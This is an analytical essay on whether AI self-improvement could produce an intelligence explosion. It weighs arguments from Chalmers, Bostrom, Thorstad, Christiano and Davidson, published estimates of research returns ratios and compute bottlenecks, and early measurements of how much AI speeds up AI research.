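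Yudkowsky made one prediction that can be compared with events. He expected a self-improving AI either to stall without outside help or to improve explosively, with only a narrow range of outcomes in between. By 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading companies while people still directed it, an intermediate state that his prediction makes unlikely. This does not clearly refute the prediction, which was about AI that improves without human help.

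### Chalmers's one example

Chalmers's version of the argument relies on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. His only historical evidence for it is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

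In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this example samples only one point on the curve, and an unusually favourable one, since Turing worked before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The example also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries may well have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and the machines he designed had no obvious ability to design anything. Chalmers allows that the argument can be run on design ability itself, which avoids part of this problem but adds no evidence. Thorstad is right that the example can't support a claim about many successive generations of machines.

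The thesis also doesn't specify the speed. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, a multiple Chalmers mentions as an example. Reaching that level takes 49 generations. If each one takes a month, the process lasts about four years, and if each takes a year, about half a century.

In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher, better than any existing teacher, trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers points out that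 a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limited capacity of the human brain may cause diminishing returns. AI may not share that limit, but finding out whether it has others requires evidence about AI research.

### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the speed of takeoff depend on a ratio in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Thorstad's account, the equation is

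rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If the AI does the work, its effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt = kI, so intelligence grows exponentially.

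To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, so each unit of intelligence becomes easier to add as the system improves. The equation becomes dI/dt = kI², with a growth exponent of 2. In his example, the first doubling takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at month 18. The same figures result if human effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months and the AI adds its own effort, initially equal to the human effort.

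Bostrom's argument for this speed assumes that recalcitrance falls, which he supports with Moore's law and advances in software. He reasons that if capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, each extra unit of capacity must take less effort than the last.

Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. He cites an economic study which found that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, and that on realistic assumptions Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

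That conclusion doesn't follow for the chips themselves. The effort per *doubling* rose eighteenfold, but recalcitrance is the effort per *unit* of capacity. With a doubling every two years, capacity rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000. Putting this rate of decline into Bostrom's equation lowers the growth exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still makes capacity infinite in a finite time.

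Thorstad's conclusion depends on his further claim that intelligence rises far more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise eighteenfold. The disagreement is therefore about what determines an AI's research effort. If that effort is proportional to the number of copies a company can run, hardware is the relevant quantity and Bostrom's premise is roughly right, but Thorstad has the better case if it depends on how intelligent each copy is.

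Bostrom also gave more specific reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Developers could simplify an emulated brain, run an AI on more hardware, or let it absorb a store of knowledge the size of the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that all of these could bring improvements, but finds no reason to think the gains would be large and lasting enough for an intelligence explosion. He is sceptical of the library example because humanity already has that knowledge. Companies have since trained language models on enormous quantities of text, and the gains were large but came over years of successive models rather than in one leap. Two other suggestions, a single decisive software insight and a switch to general reasoning, seem to him to restate the hope of an explosion without evidence for it.

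### A steep slope is not a jump

"Sudden" can mean that progress breaks from its previous trend in one step, or only that it is very fast. AI Impacts calls the first kind a discontinuity, which happens when one advance pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have predicted. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years the same gain would have taken at the old rate. Computer chess had one in 2007, when it gained a little over five years of progress at once.

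AI Impacts judged that technologies rarely jump ahead by more than about ten years of progress at once. In an early count, it had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished looking. It excluded measures that start from zero, because even the first scooter of a new model would count as infinitely many years of progress on an unimportant measure, the number of those scooters. It then considered reasons why AGI might be an exception to the low base rate and found none convincing, though it regards the question as open.

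One reason given for expecting a jump is that a developer who has built one AGI can quickly run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but on each it replaces a slightly worse one. So copying can amplify a jump that has already happened, but it would not cause one. Another proposed reason is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. But people have discovered many simple things, and jumps have remained rare.

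The low base rate matters less for the intelligence explosion itself. AI Impacts notes that each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the one before, so the loop is not strictly a discontinuity, although growth could become fast enough to look like one. The group separately objects that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world, so a feedback loop in AI would have to be exceptional.

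The measure can also make AI progress look less abrupt than it is. The jump with Claude Mythos Preview put Anthropic's index roughly four months ahead of trend, far short of ten years. But the trend itself is fast, with time horizons growing 3.6-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would be a jump of more than 350,000-fold, and far smaller jumps could still catch people unprepared.

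The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for change that is continuous but still fast. He argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, making economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as AGI would. The final step to AGI would therefore be small.

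According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. People call this a slow takeoff, though a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 5% if output doubles every fifteen years. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Economic output is an imperfect measure of takeoff, since AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous well before growth speeds up.

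Christiano's argument fails if the slightly worse version is nearly useless, and Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how that can happen. As the physicists pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After they pulled it out another twelve inches, the count kept climbing. A small change in the rod's position had made a large difference to the outcome, though even then the count rose smoothly. Progress towards AGI has so far fitted Christiano's picture better, since METR has measured many intermediate systems, from those that handle tasks of a few seconds to those that handle tasks of several hours. Nobody can yet check whether progress after AGI will follow the same pattern.

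Tom Davidson, whose model added feedback from AI research to Cotra's forecast, also expected continuous progress. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden jumps in height. Forecasts of sudden and continuous progress differ more on where the gains will accumulate than on whether change will be fast.

| Forecast | Where the gains accumulate | Expected pace |
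| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson, 2008 | Across the economy | World output doubles every week to month |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | In one AI project | Superintelligence within seconds to years of sustained self-improvement |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably in one project | Minutes to years |
| Christiano, 2018 | Widely distributed | World output doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one |
| Davidson | Across many jobs | About three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI within another year |

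### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a sustained period of exponential or faster growth after that, which would leave AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Four of his five objections are about how research and computing work, and later measurements are relevant to all four.

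**Good ideas become harder to find.** American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The difficulty comes from the ideas that remain, so better researchers would face it too. He adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

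A reader's comment below *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, points out a gap in this reasoning. Even though each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, improvement can accelerate if AI's research output, which also compounds from round to round, grows faster than the difficulty. There is good evidence that difficulty rises, but this rules out acceleration only if the added difficulty outweighs the extra labour. The returns ratio compares the two, and estimates of it so far fall on both sides of 1.

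**One slow step can limit the whole process.** Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, the slow part could be running experiments, building chip plants or generating electricity.

The arithmetic is right, but a tenfold limit on the speedup would still allow a decade of progress in a year. If 99% of the work could be sped up, the limit would be a hundredfold. Yudkowsky adds that a rational agent will try to get around an obstacle, as a company looks for a substitute when one input runs short. How large the slow part is and how hard it is to speed up are empirical questions, and the first measurements of AI's effect on research inside a frontier company are directly relevant to both.

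**Physics sets limits.** Thorstad's example is Moore's law, which many forecasters expected to end in the 2020s and others thought had already ended. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Training runs have kept growing so far because spending has risen, but spending has limits too, so Thorstad's general point still holds.

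An explosion might not need better chips, however. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a feedback loop in which the amount of hardware stays constant and only software improves. Physical limits may also be far away. Yudkowsky calculates that signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and that each neural operation gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires.

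**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad relies on this premise most, since his reading of Bostrom's evidence also depends on it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became that much more intelligent.

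The chess result depends partly on the unit of measurement, because the Elo scale is logarithmic. It also leaves out gains from better algorithms, which a self-improving AI would work on. According to Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above IBM's Deep Blue with a fifth of the computing power.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure that shows consistent exponential gains, and wrote that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon, published a year later, is such a measure. Since 2019 it has grown almost as fast as the computation used in training.

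That weakens the premise but doesn't refute it, because a time horizon measures neither general intelligence nor the ability to design better AI. Thorstad suggests that one could use the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which is efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system could complete much longer tasks after far more training on similar ones without becoming more intelligent by that definition.

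### Who carries the burden of proof

Thorstad's remaining objection is that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence, require extraordinary evidence. He argues that people should have little confidence in the singularity hypothesis until its defenders produce many excellent reasons for it.

How improbable the claim seems at the outset depends on what it is compared with. Thorstad compares it with world population, which grew so fast in the twentieth century that in a well-known 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the 2019 United Nations projection he cites shows population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The commenter who questioned his point about harder ideas prefers a comparison with the long-run history of the world economy, which some analyses describe as faster than exponential,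 and finds nothing extraordinary in supposing that such a pattern will approximately continue. Both comparisons are subject to Yudkowsky's 2013 complaint that everyone who argues from history seems to choose a different precedent and get a different answer.

Thorstad also groups exponential and hyperbolic growth together. His own transistor figures show roughly exponential growth for fifty years, across more than seven powers of ten. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, would be much more unusual over such a range.

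People who predict that progress will continue at the old rate once AI does the research also need to argue for it. The supply of research labour would then grow with AI itself, so the pace would stay the same only if research became harder at just the rate needed to cancel out the extra labour. Chalmers likewise asked opponents to specify which obstacle would stop the process and proponents to show that none would.

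Proponents of the hypothesis do bear the burden of showing that high returns would persist. Returns measured on today's systems can't show that returns will stay high over many more rounds of improvement, and neither can hominid evolution or Moore's law. There is also disagreement about how long explosive growth would have to last. Another commenter told Thorstad that a few days might be enough, because the decisive break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future. Thorstad replied that growth which soon stops would be impressive, as population growth was, but not comparable to crossing the event horizon of a black hole. The commenter's definition requires much less acceleration, so the claim would need correspondingly less evidence.

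Thorstad's demand for evidence is therefore fair for the claim that growth will carry AI orders of magnitude beyond human ability, but not for the claim that AI will only speed up AI research for a while. An unmet burden of proof justifies low confidence in a claim, not certainty that it is false. Thorstad moved partly toward this view. He described the growth assumptions as "implausible" in the abstract of an earlier version, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022), but as "undersupported" in the published abstract. His arguments better support the second description, although he still writes in the published paper that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

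## Whether research gains outrun diminishing returns and limited compute

Thorstad's figure for Moore's law comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping chips improving at the same pace took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. They also found that steady growth takes ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarise the finding in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

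Even so, self-improving AI could speed up or slow down, depending on the returns ratio, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio was about 5 even though chip makers faced much harder problems. No explosion followed, because better chips didn't supply more chip designers. AI that does AI research would add to the research effort as it improved, and a ratio of 5 would then be more than enough for acceleration. Estimates for AI software are much lower and much less certain.

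### Estimating the returns ratio

The usual method has three steps:

1. Measure software progress, as the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months.
2. Measure research input, usually by counting staff. Headcount at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which is a doubling every 9.7 months.
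3. Divide the doublings of efficiency per year by the doublings of input per year. Here that is 1.43 divided by 1.24, or about 1.15.

The division is valid only while efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates. In Jones's equation, adding researchers raises the growth rate of efficiency, rising difficulty lowers it, and growth is steady when the two effects cancel. If research input has just jumped, efficiency hasn't caught up yet and the ratio comes out too low. This may affect anyone who repeats the calculation with current data. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI coders grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

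Tadepalli lists the published estimates. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho based theirs on computer chess. In Forethought's 2025 report on a software-only explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared software doubling times in different domains with the growth of research inputs. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then made an estimate from computer vision, and Ho and Parker Whitfill made two, one from vision and one from language models.

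| Estimate | Domain | Central ratio | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Various software domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
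| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. Only the chess estimate has a central value below 1. Progress in chess is easy to measure because the standard of performance is clear, but writing a chess program is a far smaller undertaking than training a language model, so the ratio may not carry over to language models.

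The ranges understate the problem, because the answer depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Tadepalli's figure for software progress is a weighted average of four measures. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Used alone, this measure would give a ratio of 1.36, while the lowest of the four would give 0.1. The lowest measure counts only improvements that help equally at every scale, and most of the progress since 2012 came from changes that help large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho that the efficiency of the whole process of building a model rises tenfold a year. Dividing that rate by the same growth in staff gives a ratio of 2.7.

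The result also depends on how research input is measured. Headcounts include salespeople as well as researchers and leave out the computing power used for experiments. A broader measure weights each input by its share of spending, assuming that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and staff for the rest, and that computing grows 3.7-fold a year. Total research input then grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. This lowers Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to 0.80, so a reasonable change in how input is measured is enough to turn an accelerating loop into one that slows down.

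The published ratios don't account for spending on data. Researchers usually calculate software progress as the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain, so they count gains from better training data as gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of this apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data, and they found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data. If that spending has grown faster than staff, the ratios are too high.

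### The same loop with ratios of 0.7 and 1.4

Three of the six ranges above include 0.7, and five include 1.4. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, AI workers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1 in Jones's equation), and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, because the same hardware can run twice as many copies.

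With a ratio of 0.7, each doubling requires 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.7, times as much research as the one before. The workforce has only doubled, so the work takes 35% longer. With a ratio of 1.4, each doubling requires 1.64 times as much research, so a workforce twice the size finishes it in 18% less time.

| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | Months taken, ratio 0.7 | Months taken, ratio 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
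| 1st | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 4 | 16 | 9.8 |
| 3rd | 8 | 22 | 8.1 |
| 4th | 16 | 29 | 6.6 |
| 5th | 32 | 39 | 5.4 |
| 10th | 1,024 | 174 | 2.0 |
| All ten | 1,024 | 642 (over 53 years) | 58 (under 5 years) |

After the first year the two loops look identical, and after the second doubling they are about six months apart. In the equation, the loop with the higher ratio reaches infinity after 67 months. Ord's condition on generation times rules that out unless a trip around the loop can become arbitrarily short. By the tenth doubling, the loop would need a gain every two months, but each gain may take several months of training to produce.

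Duplicated work and the starting pace affect the result as much as the ratio does. If λ is 0.5 and the ratios stay the same, each doubling takes 16% longer or 9% less time than the one before, so the loops diverge more slowly. If replacing people with a vast AI workforce cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would shrink twelvefold. Even the loop that slows down would then bring a thousandfold gain in efficiency in about four and a half years. Progress could therefore be very fast for several years even with a ratio below 1, which rules out sustained acceleration.

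### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, starts from partial automation. In his model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. As AI takes over tasks in software research, chip design and other work, effective compute increases and the next system can do more tasks. Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate for its length was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

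A takeoff of about three years doesn't require software alone to sustain the acceleration, because hardware keeps improving during that time and companies keep spending more on it. Davidson separately estimated a probability of about 65% that software would sustain it alone. If that happened, he expected efficiency to improve by 100 to 1,000 times before returns fell too low for the acceleration to continue. A 1,000-fold improvement is about ten doublings, the same number as in the example above.

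The model leaves out the data and practice environments that AI needs for training. It also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. Both choices make the predicted takeoff faster. The upper end of the forecast interval is more than fifteen times the lower end, which allows for some error of this kind, but such a wide range is compatible with very different policies for preparing.

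*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast, because training runs get larger, algorithms become more efficient and companies buy more chips to run the models on. Once AI's labour is comparable to humanity's, the growth rate of the two combined must jump. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade.

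This argument assumes that thinking is the scarce input. It works best for subjects such as mathematics, and the paper predicts a smaller speed-up in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research lies somewhere in between, because researchers can do it entirely on computers but the experiments use a great deal of computing power.

### When labour cannot replace experiments

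Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If the price of labour relative to computing rises by 1%, a cost-conscious company will use σ% more computing per worker. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a large increase in one makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

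Whitfill and Wu (2025) build this into a model of AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their equation, research effort F depends on computing power for research, K, and labour, L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on computing. The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and computing doesn't, starting from equal amounts and equal weights.

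| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | About 3,200 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could at most double research effort. This limit is called a compute bottleneck. Near it, adding more AI researchers adds almost nothing, however well each company uses them.

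Whitfill and Wu work out what an explosion requires in each case:

- If σ is above 1, the usual threshold applies, and the returns ratio has to exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the ratio has to exceed 1/(1−γ). With a computing share of two-thirds, that is 3, well above every central estimate in the first table.
- If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds nothing. Progress can accelerate only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and nothing in Bloom and colleagues' data suggests it.

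To estimate σ, they collected data on wages, staff, training runs and the rental price of chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In their baseline analysis, companies used far more computing per employee as computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, AI labour could make up for fixed computing power quite well.

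The second version uses the same equation but replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace them with staff. The estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

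The same 27 observations imply either that an explosion is possible or that computing power would prevent it, depending on how one defines an experiment. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of training runs should hardly change the estimate, yet doing so changes it completely. But the version with frontier experiments relies on much weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

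Later evidence gives good reason to doubt that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That makes the ratio of experiments to training nine to one, instead of the assumed one to three. An error that stayed the same every year would leave σ unchanged, but nobody has shown that the ratio was constant.

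The bottleneck also depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. A company that can learn what it needs from a model a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments. The limit would stay where it is if human and AI researchers kept the same skill at this, but it would keep rising if AI kept getting better at choosing and interpreting small experiments. People who doubt the bottleneck expect something like this improvement. Whitfill and Wu can't test for it with their historical data because they assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

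A shortage of computing power could also hold back software progress by limiting the size of training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of AI model with and without particular innovations. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a theoretical model in which new algorithms make AI more capable only if training runs keep growing. But algorithms may depend on scale because computing power kept growing. Companies expected to have more of it every year, so their researchers had little reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed amount. A company whose computing power stopped growing might start to find them.

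### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

The returns ratio treats a larger number of AI workers as equivalent to better ones. Tadepalli's October 2026 model drops this assumption by dividing AI research into many tasks, all of which matter to the result. AI can progress in *capability*, the share of the tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

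Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both efficiency and capability to exceed 1, and the lower return eventually limits the rate of progress. If only efficiency improves, companies can do far more of the work AI can already do, but progress is limited by the tasks that still need people. Improving only capability lets AI take on more of those tasks, but the same number of AI workers has to be divided among them.

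Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from METR's time horizons. A longer horizon lets AI take over longer tasks, so the estimate depends on how a researcher's work is divided among tasks of different lengths. In METR's own suite, the hours of work fall off towards the longer tasks, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. The resulting ratio is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

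The 60% figure is shaky because it comes from only 15 tasks, each between four and 18.5 hours long, which METR chose to test AI models, not to represent AI researchers' daily work. Using all tasks longer than one hour would lower the ratio to about 1.4, which still passes the threshold. The conclusion that capability is growing fast enough therefore holds under this change, though not under every combination of unfavourable inputs.

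The efficiency ratio, at 1.07, is the closer of the two to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the published ranges. Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them, and in another 37% only the capability ratio did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, against 24% for the other five inputs together.

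The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it doesn't capture the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu examine and may overstate how much AI speeds up research. It may also understate the speedup, because it counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Forecasts such as *AI 2027* rely heavily on superhuman research judgement, so the model is of little use for assessing them.

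### How strong the loop is now

All the returns ratios above describe what would happen if AI supplied the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them academic economists, ask instead how strong the feedback is today, while people still do much of the work. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = returns ratio × growth in research effort per unit of capability × growth in capability from better software

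A result above 1 means that AI progress can accelerate with no further growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and set the returns ratio at 1, because efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. From the historical link between training computation and the index, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, research effort then has to double over those 4.5 points, or grow by about 15% per point. Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so the company would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

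They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in their own output, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were right, the loop strength would be only about 0.6.

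In METR's July note about the work, two of the paper's economists called this calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They considered several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least sure how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

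Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates from current data that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He credits the model behind his chart to the same group of economists. If 15% per point is the threshold, his estimate corresponds to a gain of 1.5% to 3% per point, well below the economists' 9%.

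Much of that difference could come from how one converts faster employees into faster research. Suppose labour accounts for a third of the cost of research and computing for the rest. A fourfold gain in employees' output then raises total research effort by less than 60%, or about 3% per point, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger. If the gain is only twofold, the loop would have to be about eleven times stronger. Naam's range therefore follows from fairly ordinary assumptions, and 9% looks like an upper estimate for the period.

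Davidson's 65% chance of a software-driven acceleration seems to contradict this, but Naam's calculation and his describe different stages.

| Calculation | Who does the research | Loop strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naam | People and AI, at present | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, accepting the fourfold gain | People and AI, since February 2025 | About 0.6 |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI only | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 |

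The returns ratio explains little of the gap. It is 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model and 1.2 in Davidson and Houlden's central estimate. The models differ mainly in how much research effort rises when AI improves. In Davidson's fully automated loop, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers and therefore research effort. Today research effort rises far less, because people still supply much of the labour and experiments take up much of the budget.

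Under Cunningham and colleagues' formula, running AI researchers would have to account for between half and all of a company's research spending for the loop to reach the threshold. This uses their estimate that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the model. If the share reached 100%, the loop strength would be between 1 and 2, close to what Davidson's approach gives. Naam could therefore be right about the loop in 2026 and Davidson about a later one.

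They disagree mainly over whether AI labour can ever become most of what research needs. If experiments remain essential and expensive, companies will have to keep spending heavily on them, and the loop will stay much weaker than it would be with full automation. Naam's estimate of the loop's present strength is weak evidence on this, because that strength is changing. Cunningham and colleagues think the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could do the same.

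More capable AI earns its developer more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Software and spending together could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower, and it also depends on things outside research, such as whether data centres get built. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

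Growth could pass the threshold and later fall back below it. The parts of training that AI cannot improve could come to hold back the rest, as in Thorstad's argument about slow steps. Growth also slows when there is little room left for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth in spurts, first in work that a computer can check automatically. These gains may not carry over to the skills that matter to the rest of the economy.

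The cleanest way to measure the bottleneck would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare how much they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that this would be expensive and suggest using AI workers in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish what they spend on running AI for research, as they found no data on it. In their model, the share of research spending that goes on running AI helps determine how much research effort rises when AI improves, which is the hardest of the three numbers in their formula to measure.

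## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

There are two ways to express how much AI speeds up AI research. *Labour uplift* is how many times more research work people get done with AI than without it. *Research acceleration* is how many times faster AI progress as a whole runs than before. Acceleration is smaller than uplift because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Many disagreements about how much AI helps come from comparing one of these numbers with the other.

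### Asking people how much AI helps them

The easiest way to estimate labour uplift is to ask people, but METR has shown that they can get even the direction wrong. In a trial in the first half of 2025, METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to resolve software issues and randomly chose which issues they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). On a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, they spent about 120 minutes with it and thought they had spent about 80, so they misjudged the effect by a factor of about 1.5.

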